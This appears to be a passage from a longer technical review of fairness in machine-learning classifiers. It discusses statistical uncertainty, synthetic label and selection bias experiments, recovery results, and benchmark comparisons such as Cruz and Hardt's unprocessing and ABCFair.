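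Group rates also show when a method reaches parity by giving nearly everyone the same label. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) tested four methods that alter the data before a model is trained on it. One of them, Learned Fair Representations, reduced the number of positive labels in the COMPAS data from 2,795 to 161 out of 5,278 people. The difference between the groups' positive rates fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is close to parity, but the ratio between the rates stayed at 0.79. On the German credit data, the method labelled all 1,000 applicants positive, which gives perfect scores on both measures but doesn't help a lender distinguish between applicants.

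### Uncertainty about the scores

The scores of Methods A, B and C are estimates from a test sample. With 2,000 test applicants, half from each group, and approval rates of about 50% in both groups, a gap of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.14, and a gap of 0.05 has one from about 0.01 to 0.09. These intervals overlap, so the ranking by gap may be due to chance in the sample.

The difference between two methods can be clear even when their intervals overlap, because both methods are tested on the same applicants. If exactly one of A and B is correct for 6% of applicants, the standard error of the two-point difference in accuracy is 0.5 points, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points and no clear result. Papers should therefore report an interval for the difference. Franco and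 colleagues warn that the spread across their five repeated runs is not such an interval and cannot show that one model is better than another.

A whole frontier is uncertain in the same way. Taufiq and colleagues plotted the frontier of one model on two different test samples from the COMPAS data. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve had visibly larger gaps than the other, and a reader who took them for two methods would have rejected the first. To prevent this mistake, they estimate a range for the true frontier, which they define as the smallest gap that any model of a given type can reach with an accuracy of at least $\psi$:

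$$\tau^*(\psi)=\min_h\ \text{gap}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{acc}(h)\ge\psi.$$

Tracing this curve normally means training hundreds of models, each with a different penalty $\lambda$ on unfairness. Taufiq and colleagues train one neural network that takes $\lambda$ as an extra input, so a user can move along the curve afterwards by changing that number. They then measure the network's accuracy and gap on a separate calibration sample and put an interval around each. For accuracy, the simplest interval extends on either side by

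$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the calibration sample and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. With 2,000 people and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.03.

If the network is at least 79% accurate and its gap is at most 0.14, then the smallest achievable gap at 79% accuracy is at most 0.14, which gives the upper end of the range for the frontier. The lower end is harder to find because we can't tell from a trained network how much better an ideal one could be, so the method also has to allow for that difference.

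A method with a gap above the range is probably worse than it needs to be, and sampling error cannot explain the excess. A method inside the range may be as good as any. The range covers the frontier at one point at a time, not the whole curve at once, and it applies only to the type of model under study.

Choosing settings by their test scores adds another error. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings whose true accuracy is 0.80, tests each on 1,000 people and reports the best. If the errors were independent, the best score would average about 0.824, and the method would seem to beat Method A. Settings tested on the same people share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favors the method with more settings to try. Picking the setting with the smallest gap understates the gap in the same way.

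The remedy is to choose settings on one part of the data, the validation set, and report results on a separate test set. Software by Özbulak and colleagues can either find the undominated settings on the validation data and then show their results on the test data, or draw the frontier directly from the test data. Only the first option matches what a hospital can do, because a hospital has to choose a threshold before it sees its patients. Some settings that were undominated on the validation data will be dominated on the test data, and the test results should include them.

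## Experiments on data whose bias is known

A separate test set guards against settings that do well only by chance, but it doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong. The test records usually come from the same source as the training records, so they contain the same label bias. Each time a fair model disagrees with a wrong record, its measured accuracy falls.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay. The records wrongly list 20 of group B's repayers as defaulters. The lender compares an ordinary model trained on those records with a fair model that approves 60% of each group. In group A, both models approve 54 repayers and six defaulters. In group B, the ordinary model approves 36 correctly recorded repayers, two mislabelled repayers and two actual defaulters. The fair model approves the same 36 correctly recorded repayers, along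 with 18 mislabelled repayers and six actual defaulters.

| Model | Approval rate, A / B | Gap | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 90% | 82% |
| Fair | 60% / 60% | 0 | 80% | 88% |

The fair model makes a third fewer mistakes about the true outcomes than the other model, even though its accuracy measured against the records is ten points lower. The lender cannot calculate the last column because it has only the records, so researchers build datasets for which they know both the recorded and the true outcomes.

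### How researchers build the data

The experimenter generates a population whose outcomes are fair by some definition, such as equal base rates, and then adds bias of a chosen type and strength. The experimenter trains models on the altered data and tests them against both the altered and the original outcomes. Repeating this at several strengths shows how the results depend on the strength of the bias.

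Researchers most often study label bias and selection bias. Selection bias means that some kinds of people are more likely than others to be in the data. The table shows each type applied to 1,000 people in group B, at a strength of 20%.

| Group B's data | Listed as repaying | Listed as defaulting | Recorded base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Label bias: 20% of repayers listed as defaulters | 480 | 520 | 48% |
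| Selection bias: 20% of repayers missing | 480 | 400 | 55% |

Label bias and selection bias both make group B look less creditworthy, but label bias leaves the same 1,000 people in the data, while selection bias changes who is included.

Recent generators offer more types of bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives each simulated person several yes/no features and a positive outcome if the weighted sum of those features, plus random noise, exceeds a threshold. Three settings control label bias, errors in recording one group's features, and past disadvantage that has affected the features. In the label bias experiments, the generator also flips 10% of labels at random, so the records contain ordinary errors too. The generator adapts Bias on Demand, a 2023 generator that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reprints.

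*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) simulates a loan application process in which two demographic groups face systemic biases. It trains classifiers on the resulting records and examines how fairness methods change the classifiers' use of each feature. *FairSelect* (2026) takes a similar approach to clinical predictions, with one baseline dataset that has no dominant bias and several others that each isolate one source of bias, such as a shift in one group's measurements. Developers can use these datasets to check whether a method corrects the bias it is meant to correct.

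A researcher can also start from real records, treat their outcomes as correct and add bias to a copy. The features then have realistic relationships, but any bias already in the records is also treated as correct.

### The trade-off on biased and unbiased labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*. They simulated data in which neither the features nor the unbiased outcomes depended on the sensitive attribute, and then added label bias. They compared six classifiers:

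- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels;
- the same classifier trained on the unbiased labels, which is an ideal that no real developer could build;
- random guesses that follow the biased labels' distribution;
- reweighing, which weights the training records so that outcome and group are unrelated;
- a classifier with a penalty on the squared gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities;
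- a semi-supervised classifier, which has the same penalty but calculates it on extra data without outcomes.

They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions, and accuracy by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. They calculated F1 for each class and averaged the scores in proportion to class size. They repeated each experiment on ten random datasets.

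The fair classifiers sometimes scored lower than the ordinary one against the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off. They scored higher when the unbiased labels were used instead, and their lead grew as the label bias increased.

Wick and colleagues then repeated the test on the COMPAS data, treating recorded reoffending as unbiased and adding label bias to it. When they first removed some records to equalise the groups' base rates, the pattern was the same. When they kept the original base rates, the fair classifiers did worse, even on the unbiased labels, until the added bias was strong enough, and then they did better. A parity requirement removes both the false difference that label bias creates and any real difference between the groups, so it can improve accuracy if the false difference is larger.

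In a second experiment, they kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases from the protected group less likely to appear in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. The classifiers trained with reweighing and with the penalty on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. All three lost accuracy on both sets of labels as the selection bias grew. Only the semi-supervised classifier stayed close to parity, and it was more accurate than the ordinary one on both sets.

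One could object that the result is circular, since a method that enforces parity should do well on data generated with parity. Wick and colleagues reply that enforcing parity does not guarantee accuracy, because random guesses also satisfy parity but are inaccurate. This answers only part of the objection, since their data show that parity can recover accuracy, but only in a population where parity is true.

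One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) noted that its semi-supervised method depends on unlabelled data free of selection bias, and that it isn't obvious how to collect such data. Another criticised the small datasets and the comparison with only one earlier fairness method, and noted that Fish and colleagues had already tested fair models on simulated label bias. The same reviewer suspected that the paper was attacking a straw man, because many papers do state that their accuracy falls only when measured against biased labels. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that the confusion might be more common than they had thought. The conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

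### The type of bias and the meaning of "fair"

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, explain mathematically why the same methods succeeded against label bias and failed against selection bias. They distinguish two assumptions about the unbiased world. The first is that the groups have equal base rates. The second is that people with the same characteristics have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. If a smaller share of group B has a degree, an employer who hires graduates at a higher rate can satisfy the second assumption but not the first. Wick and colleagues call the first assumption "we're all equal", while Favier and colleagues use that phrase for the second. Wick and colleagues' simulated data satisfied both assumptions.

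Suppose base rates are equal in the unbiased data. Label bias changes the recorded outcomes but not the people in the data, so a given model approves the same share of each group on the biased data as on the unbiased data. A developer who closes the approval gap on the biased data therefore also closes it on the unbiased data.

Selection bias breaks this link. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half with strong finances and a 90% chance of repaying and half with weak finances and a 10% chance. The most accurate rule approves the 500 strong applicants in each group. Now suppose half of group B's repayers are missing from the data:

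| Group B | Repayers | Defaulters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong finances, all people | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Strong finances, in the data | 225 | 50 | 275 |
| Weak finances, all people | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Weak finances, in the data | 25 | 450 | 475 |

On these data, the best rule approves 275 of 750 people in group B, or 37%, against 50% in group A. A lender that requires 50% in both groups has to approve another 100 people with weak finances, 21% of those in the data. When it applies this policy to everyone, it approves about 61% of group B and 50% of group A, and its accuracy in group B falls from 90% to 82%. Favier and colleagues prove in general that if selection bias harms one group and not the other, the fair model has a gap on the biased data, so a method that removes that gap overcorrects.

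This explains most of Wick and colleagues' results. The semi-supervised classifier did well because the data it used to measure the gap had no selection bias. A lender might approximate such data by using all applicants instead of only those who got loans, but people choose whether to apply, so applicants may not be representative either.

Under the second assumption, a developer may be able to correct label bias by leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model, if the other characteristics do not reveal it. Requiring equal approval rates could make such a model worse, because the groups may really differ in the characteristics that matter.

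The theory explains the results of reweighing less well. In the example, counting each remaining group B repayer twice would restore the original proportions exactly, so reweighing should correct selection bias. But it overcorrected in Wick and colleagues' experiment, where the data also contained label bias. It also did worse than expected in Favier and colleagues' simulation, where they added each type of bias to data with equal base rates and tested five methods over ten repetitions. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that their random forest may respond less to weights than other models do.

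In the same simulation, adversarial debiasing did best overall against label bias but did poorly against selection bias. This method trains a model so that a second model cannot infer people's groups from its predictions. Disparate Impact Remover, which adjusts each feature separately, held up better than the other methods as the bias increased. Favier and colleagues attribute this to their generator, which also created each feature separately. A synthetic benchmark can therefore favour a method that shares its assumptions, so developers should compare methods on data from more than one generator.

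They also found that the ordinary classifier's accuracy on biased labels fell as label bias increased, then rose again when the bias became so extreme that a person's group alone predicted the recorded outcome. High accuracy on biased records can therefore result from severe discrimination in them.

### When a fairness requirement recovers the best model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when training on biased data with a fairness requirement produces the most accurate model for the true outcomes. They assume that the most accurate model approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate, $\eta$, for each, with its errors spread evenly.

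In the paper's example, $\eta$ is one third, so of 300 people in group B whom the best model approves, 200 would repay and 100 would default. If two thirds of group B's repayers are missing from the training data, about 67 repayers and 100 defaulters remain. Ordinary training then produces a model that refuses everyone in group B.

An equal opportunity requirement can prevent this. Since repayers go missing at random, those who remain are representative, and the best model still has equal true positive rates on the biased data. Refusing all of group B would bring that group's rate to zero, so the lender would have to refuse all of group A too. This would cause too many errors if group A is large. If $r$ is group B's share of the population and $\beta$ is the share of its repayers who remain in the data, the requirement recovers the best model whenever

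$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big((1-\eta)\beta-\eta\big)>0.$$

In the example, if group B is a third of the population, the left side is 0.19, so the method works. With groups of equal size, $\eta$ = 0.4 and only 10% of group B's repayers remaining, the left side is −0.07, and training with the requirement produces a model that refuses everybody. Blum and Stangl prove a similar result for label bias and for both biases together. If group B is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter, equal opportunity recovers the best model however strong the biases are.

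Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds recovers the best model when repayers are missing, but not when they are mislabelled. Approving a mislabelled repayer looks like a false positive, so the best model appears to have a higher false positive rate in group B. Demographic parity fails when repayers are missing, for the reason shown in the example of strong and weak finances. Blum and Stangl write that it has similar limitations under label bias, but this conflicts with Favier and colleagues' result. Mislabelling doesn't change anyone's characteristics, so the best model still approves equal shares of both groups.

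Reweighting the data to match group A's base rate corrects for missing records or wrong labels alone but can fail when both are present. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B would repay, the same 25% as in group A. The data omit two thirds of the 600 defaulters and list half of the repayers as defaulters. The data then contain 100 recorded repayers among 400 people, which is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing and half of group B's repayers keep the wrong label.

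These proofs assume unlimited data and equal base rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to any distribution of data, as long as the most accurate model of the chosen type is robust and already fair on the true outcomes, and the biases satisfy some simple conditions.

A related question is whether a model that satisfies a criterion on biased data also satisfies it on clean data. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, answer it for lenders that set a score threshold for each group:

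| Error in the training data | Still equal on clean data | Generally unequal on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in the disadvantaged group listed as defaulters | Approval rates, true positive rates | False positive rates |
| Defaulters in the advantaged group listed as repayers | Approval rates, false positive rates | True positive rates |
| Disadvantaged group's scores understated | None | All three |

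A fairness criterion can still be measured correctly on mislabeled data if the people it is computed from remain representative. When some repayers in group B are randomly mislabeled as defaulters, those still recorded as repayers resemble all repayers in the group, so their approval rate is correct. But the recorded defaulters now include repayers, which distorts the false positive rate.

However, the errors must fall at random. The lender's recorded true positive rates were misleading because the late postings by one payment processor did not fall at random.

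Even when a criterion still holds, the lender chooses different thresholds than it would with clean data. Mislabelling repayers in group B raises the thresholds for both groups under all three criteria, because each criterion links the two thresholds. Errors in group B's records therefore make it harder for group A's applicants to get loans.

Liao and Naghizadeh added a known bias to US credit score data by treating the repayment rates as correct and lowering those of Black borrowers in the training data. Without a fairness requirement, the most profitable rule refused all Black applicants even at fairly low levels of bias. Every fairness requirement they tested prevented this. They also flipped labels in the Adult income data and the German credit data, averaging results over 10 and 30 runs respectively. Models trained with a fairness requirement were sometimes more accurate on the unaltered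 test data than models trained without one.

### Bias added to real fraud records

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, started from more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They assigned each applicant to an artificial group, A or B, so they could control how group membership related to fraud. They created ten versions of the data for each type of bias, trained six kinds of model on the first six months and tested them on the last two. The bank would not accept flagging more than 5% of honest applicants, so they compared the models at that false positive rate.

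| Relationship between group and fraud | Result |
|---|---|
| None, but one group is much larger | Fair on average, with large differences between versions |
| Group A has two or four times the fraud rate | More false alarms in group A, less missed fraud |
| Fraud is harder to detect in group A | More false alarms and more missed fraud in group A |
| Honest applicants in group A mislabelled as fraudulent in training | More false alarms in group A |
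| Group A has more fraud, but mislabelling hides the difference in training | Roughly equal error rates |

The last row shows that wrong labels can reduce a gap as well as create one. Some fairness methods deliberately change training labels for this reason.

The best remedy also depended on the type of bias. Withholding group membership from the model was enough to balance error rates when the only bias was that group A had more fraud, but it widened the gap in false alarms when group A's fraud was harder to detect. Random forests were the least fair and most variable models when group A's fraud was harder to detect, but the fairest under the other biases. A ranking of models from an experiment with one type of bias may therefore not hold for another.

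The first row shows that a single experiment can mislead. When 99% of applicants belonged to one group, models could be clearly unfair on one version of the data and fair on another, although group membership was assigned at random in both. The experiment also assumes that the bank's fraud labels are correct, but the bank has the same selective labels problem as a lender, so some applicants it blocked may have been honest.

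### Pupils with two sets of labels

In all these experiments, a researcher decided how the bias worked, but human prejudice may be less regular. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore collected biased labels from people. They took existing records of secondary school pupils and asked participants to predict from a description whether each pupil would succeed. The predictions were biased against male pupils. The dataset contains both a human prediction and the actual result for each pupil.

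In 2024, Defrance and colleagues compared ten fairness methods with an ordinary neural network, using data on 856 of these pupils. They trained every model on the human guesses, with sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes. They varied how strongly each method enforced fairness and averaged the results over five random splits into training and test data.

As the gap in approval rates narrowed, the models' accuracy fell when tested against more human guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but rose when tested against the pupils' actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who had only the guesses would have tended to choose the wrong method.

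This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give that the reversal can happen with real human bias, but it comes from one small dataset. With 200 pupils in a test set, an accuracy of 0.80 would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the exact order of similar methods is uncertain. The guesses may also differ from the results simply because the participants knew little about each pupil. Defrance and colleagues call the actual results less biased rather than unbiased, because unfair treatment at school can affect whether a pupil passes.

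### Estimating the bias in real records

When an experimenter changes only the bias in a dataset, the experiment can show that the bias caused a change in the results, but not how much bias a bank's or a court's records contain. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

Records alone can sometimes rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues give an example with 63 men and 37 women, whose recorded outcomes are positive in these proportions:

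| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |

Suppose the records contain label bias that changes outcomes at random within each sex. Every man with a doctorate has a positive outcome, so none of the men's positive outcomes can have been changed to negative. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive outcome, so none of the men's negative outcomes can have been changed to positive. The men's recorded base rate of 71% must then be correct. Among women, at most a third of positive outcomes can have been changed to negative, so their true base rate is between 27% and 41%. Label bias of this kind cannot explain the whole difference between the men's and women's base rates.

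The same records also fit the assumption that men and women with the same degree have equal chances. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every degree level, as would happen if a third of women's positive outcomes had been recorded as negative. The conclusion depends on an assumption about fairness that cannot be tested with the records. In another example, the records are consistent with any true base rate from one third to two thirds. These calculations also need exact probabilities for each kind of person, which a real dataset can only estimate, and they assume that bias depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

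Methods that correct labels are also hard to check on real data. *FAIRLABEL* (2023) proposes an algorithm that changes the labels it classifies as biased. Its developers note that nobody can re-assess old loan or job applications, because the detailed information is gone. They therefore had to generate biased data to check whether the algorithm changed the right labels.

To measure label bias directly, an institution needs some outcomes that the biased process did not produce. *Fairness On The Ground* describes how to compare human labels with such outcomes using signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures separately how well people tell cases apart and how readily they give a particular answer. A lender could obtain such outcomes by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repays.

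## Comparisons of fairness methods on public datasets

Most comparisons of fairness methods use public datasets, such as census answers or court records, and rely on the recorded outcomes alone. Their results differ on which kind of method works best, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparisons.

### The standard experiment

To compare fairness methods, a researcher picks several of them and a few tabular datasets, with one row per person and one column per characteristic. For each dataset, the researcher splits the rows at random into training and test sets, trains an ordinary model and one fair model per method, and calculates one accuracy measure and one or more fairness gaps on the test set. Researchers repeat this over several random splits, often five or ten, to get an average and a spread for each method. They also run each method at several strengths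 and plot accuracy against the fairness gap.

A fairness method can act in three places:

| Place | What the method changes | Example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (pre-processing) | The training records | Reweighing | The training data |
| Training (in-processing) | The learning algorithm | A penalty on the gap | Control over training |
| Outputs (post-processing) | The trained model's scores or decisions | A threshold for each group | Each person's group at decision time |

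The last column is often enough to choose a method without comparing results. A lender that buys its scores from another company can change only the outputs. A lender that is not allowed to ask applicants about race cannot set thresholds by race, but it may still be able to train its model with a fairness penalty if it knows the race of past borrowers.

Researchers have to measure the gap after training, even for methods that act on the data. Oldfield and colleagues also measured it in the training labels, before and after applying each of four data-stage methods. Reweighing removed the gap in the labels, and Disparate Impact Remover left it unchanged. Both results follow from how the methods work; Disparate Impact Remover, for example, never changes the labels. Neither result is enough to predict how a model trained on the altered data will behave. When the researchers trained a logistic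 regression on the reweighed Adult data, most of its gaps were smaller across the range of thresholds than without reweighing, and its balanced accuracy was about the same.

### Early benchmarks

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler et al., 2019) was one of the first broad comparisons. According to Defrance and colleagues, it covered one data-stage method and three training-stage methods under seven fairness criteria, and was among the first to consider several sensitive attributes together. Its best-known finding is that the results depended on how the data were split into training and test sets.

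The Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*) is much larger. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) observed that five earlier papers reported accuracies from 0.68 to 0.85 on the Adult income data. They therefore prepared every dataset in the same way and ran 45,079 experiments on ten tabular tasks, four tasks with photographs of faces, and a collection of online comments. They tested only training-stage methods.

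HSIC, which penalises any statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, not just a difference in averages, performed best overall. Its lead was clearest on tabular data, and it did relatively worse on images. For most methods, a stronger fairness setting reliably produced a smaller fairness gap. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, with scattered results and no clear trade-off curve. On tabular data and images, fairness gaps also varied far more than accuracy between runs of the same method, so a single run is a less reliable guide to a method's fairness than to its accuracy.

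Neither benchmark included a method that adjusts a model's outputs, so their results can be used to rank the training-stage methods but don't show whether an ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group would have done just as well.

### Two errors in comparisons with group thresholds

Hardt and colleagues proposed group thresholds for equalized odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked these claims and identified two common errors. They measure the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either error rate:

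$$\text{gap}=\max_{a,b}\,\max\big(|\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}_b|,\;|\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_b|\big).$$

The table shows hypothetical results for a lender. Gradient boosting is a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient boosting | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Gradient boosting trained with a fairness penalty | 0.78 | 0.04 |
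| Ordinary gradient boosting, group thresholds, exact parity | 0.77 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient boosting, group thresholds, gap up to 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary logistic regression, group thresholds, gap up to 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

**Unequal degrees of parity.** Training-stage methods usually leave a small gap, but researchers have usually applied group thresholds with exact parity because popular software packages offered no efficient way to allow a small gap. A paper that compares the second and third rows will find the penalty one point more accurate, but when both methods have a gap of 0.04, the thresholds are one point more accurate.

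Exact parity reduces accuracy because the lender usually has to make some decisions at random in the groups that are easier to predict. If the lender tolerates a small gap, it can move each group back towards that group's best point on the ROC curve. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need for random decisions. Their software finds the most accurate thresholds for any tolerance.

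A comparison of fairness methods can mislead when the methods use different base models. For example, if a paper adds a fairness penalty to gradient boosting but applies group thresholds to a logistic regression, the penalty may appear to have an advantage that actually comes from gradient boosting.

### Unprocessing

The second error is hard to correct because a model trained with a fairness penalty has no ordinary version to compare with the other base models. Cruz and Hardt create one through "unprocessing", which keeps the model's scores and chooses the threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, with no limit on the gap between groups.

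In the example, unprocessing might raise the penalised model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.80 while its gap widens from 0.04 to 0.19. The ordinary model reaches 0.82, so its scores carry more information about who will repay. If the more accurate scores stay ahead at every size of gap, the lender should start from the ordinary model whatever gap it is aiming for. Cruz and Hardt tested whether this holds on real data, in five steps:

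1. They trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, with randomly chosen settings, on 60% of the data.
2. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set of 20%.
3. They picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and ignored its fairness.
4. They found the best group thresholds for that model's scores at every tolerance from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of 0.01.
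5. On the remaining 20%, they compared these versions of one model with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

The 20 methods are four ordinary models (gradient boosting, random forest, neural network and logistic regression) and 16 combinations of them with five fairness methods. Learned Fair Representations and a "correlation remover" transform the data, and each works with all four models. The other three methods change the training. Exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly reweights the records and retrains the model, works with all four models, and a simpler grid search over such weights works with three. FairGBM, which Cruz helped develop, is a form of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints.

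The last step favours the competing methods because, with 1,000 models evaluated on the test set, some will look good by luck. Cruz and Hardt, by contrast, chose their model and its thresholds before they saw the test data.

### Results on census tasks

The experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each, and compared four racial groups. A second round used the same tasks with only the two largest groups, and a third used a survey of medical spending, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 settings.

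In every setting, applying group thresholds to the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The data-stage methods did poorly, and Learned Fair Representations could reach a small gap only with a large loss of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM were the strongest of the other methods, but exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds once the model's scores have been computed.

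Gradient boosting produced the most accurate scores on all five census tasks, but on three of them Cruz and Hardt had combined it with a fairness method, either the correlation remover or grid search. Some fairness methods also had higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient boosting, possibly because they use more computing. A developer who follows the recipe should therefore include models trained with fairness methods among the candidates, then unprocess them all and choose among them by accuracy.

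Some of the 11 settings are weak tests. With two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks and below 0.01 on two of them, so there was almost nothing to correct. The medical survey has only 49,075 people, and its confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a modest advantage for another method.

The result agrees with the theory that thresholds are close to optimal when scores are close to the true probabilities. Gradient boosting probably comes close to the best possible scores on large tables, but other models may not do so on images or text, so the result may not hold there. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed examples in which thresholds on the most accurate model are not the best choice. No such example appeared among the 11,000 models, but Cruz and Hardt suggest that small datasets are a likely place to look for them.

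The comparison measured only accuracy and equalized odds, so the result does not cover calibration by group or a cap on each group's error. It also assumes that the decision maker knows each person's group and may use it. A lender without that information has to choose among the data-stage and training-stage methods. Of these, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM gave better trade-offs than the two data-stage methods.

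### When the accuracy measure decides the winner

ABCFair, the benchmark by Defrance and colleagues, includes Cruz and Hardt's thresholding software as one of its ten methods. On a census task that asks whether a person has public health insurance, group thresholds were among the worst methods in one table and the best in another. The base model is a neural network in both tables. These are the results for five of the ten methods when people belong to two groups:

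| Method | AUC, score gap up to 0.01 | AUC, score gap up to 0.05 | Accuracy, decision gap up to 0.01 | Accuracy, decision gap up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 69.5% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 70.5% | 71.1% | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| Prejudice Remover (a training penalty) | 81.2% | 81.2% | not reached | 78.9% |
| Fairret (a training penalty) | 81.1% | 81.2% | not reached | 78.5% |
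| Label flipping (changes training labels) | 81.2% | 81.2% | not reached | 78.7% |

The ordinary network has an AUC of 81.2% and an accuracy of 78.8%. At the strictest limit, group thresholds appear to reduce AUC by 11.7 points without reducing accuracy.

One reason is that the AUC table limits the gap in the groups' average scores, while the accuracy table limits the gap in their rates of positive decisions. The ordinary network's gap is 0.046 in scores and 0.11 in decisions. ABCFair's gaps are relative, so if a model gives 20% of people a positive decision, a limit of 0.01 keeps every group between 19.8% and 20.2%. A penalty on the scores can meet such a limit for average scores and still leave unequal shares of the groups above the threshold. Eight of the ten methods never brought the decision gap down to 0.01 at any strength Defrance and colleagues tried.

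The other reason is that AUC penalises any method that outputs only yes or no. Two people with the same answer tie, and a tie counts as half a success. A positive case beats a negative one outright only if the model approves the first and refuses the second, which has probability $\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})$. They tie if the model approves both or refuses both. The AUC is therefore

$$\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})+\tfrac12\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big]=\frac{\text{TPR}+(1-\text{FPR})}{2},$$

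which is balanced accuracy. Consider again the three repayers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the two defaulters with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The AUC of the scores is 0.83. If the lender applies a threshold of 0.5 and keeps only the decisions, it approves two of the three repayers and one of the two defaulters, and the AUC falls to 0.58. No fairness requirement was involved.

The same thing happened in ABCFair. When the score gap can be up to 0.05, the ordinary network meets the limit without correction, but group thresholds reach only 69.6%. Tightening the limit to 0.01 lowers that by 0.1 points, so nearly all of the 11.7-point loss comes from replacing scores with decisions. The two figures for group thresholds are compatible. For example, if 30% of people have public insurance, a model that correctly classifies 46% of them and 93% of the others has an accuracy of 79% and a balanced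 accuracy of 69.5%.

The relevant table depends on whether the lender needs scores or only decisions. If a loan officer reads the scores, a training penalty is the better choice, because yes/no answers throw away useful information. If the lender only needs decisions, group thresholds do at least as well as any other method in the benchmark and can meet a much stricter fairness limit. The AUC table does not show that correcting scores after training is a worse approach, because ABCFair included no method that adjusts each group's scores, as the barycentre method does for predicted marks. ABCFair's developers also wrote Fairret, one of the methods in the benchmark.

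With two groups, the methods that act on decisions perform almost equally on this task. Six of the seven that qualify at a limit of 0.05 are within 0.4 points of each other. Han and colleagues consider the task unsuitable for fairness tests because their ordinary model's positive rates differed by only 2.1 percentage points between men and women and 0.5 points between racial groups.

Fairness was harder to achieve when Defrance and colleagues also divided people by every combination of sex, age and race. Even with a decision gap of up to 0.50 allowed, only group thresholds (78.3%) and exponentiated gradient (72.3%) qualified. When the gap was measured on scores instead of decisions, one version of Fairret kept its full AUC of 81.2% at a gap of up to 0.20, while Prejudice Remover's AUC fell to 79.2% and that of group thresholds to 68.0%.

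### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work trains neural networks under an explicit limit on the difference between groups, instead of adding a penalty. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms for this on the income records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white, and averaged the results over ten runs. The limit applied to the difference in average training loss rather than in approval rates, because approval rates change in jumps and the usual training algorithms need a quantity that changes smoothly.

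Their measure of the gap in positive predictions is half the difference between two groups, so the table doubles it.

| Training method | Test error | Difference in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 19.6 points |
| Fairret penalty | 21.1% | 18.2 points |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 20.6 points |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 16.6 points |
| Stochastic ghost | 23.9% | 17.2 points |
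| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 11.6 points |

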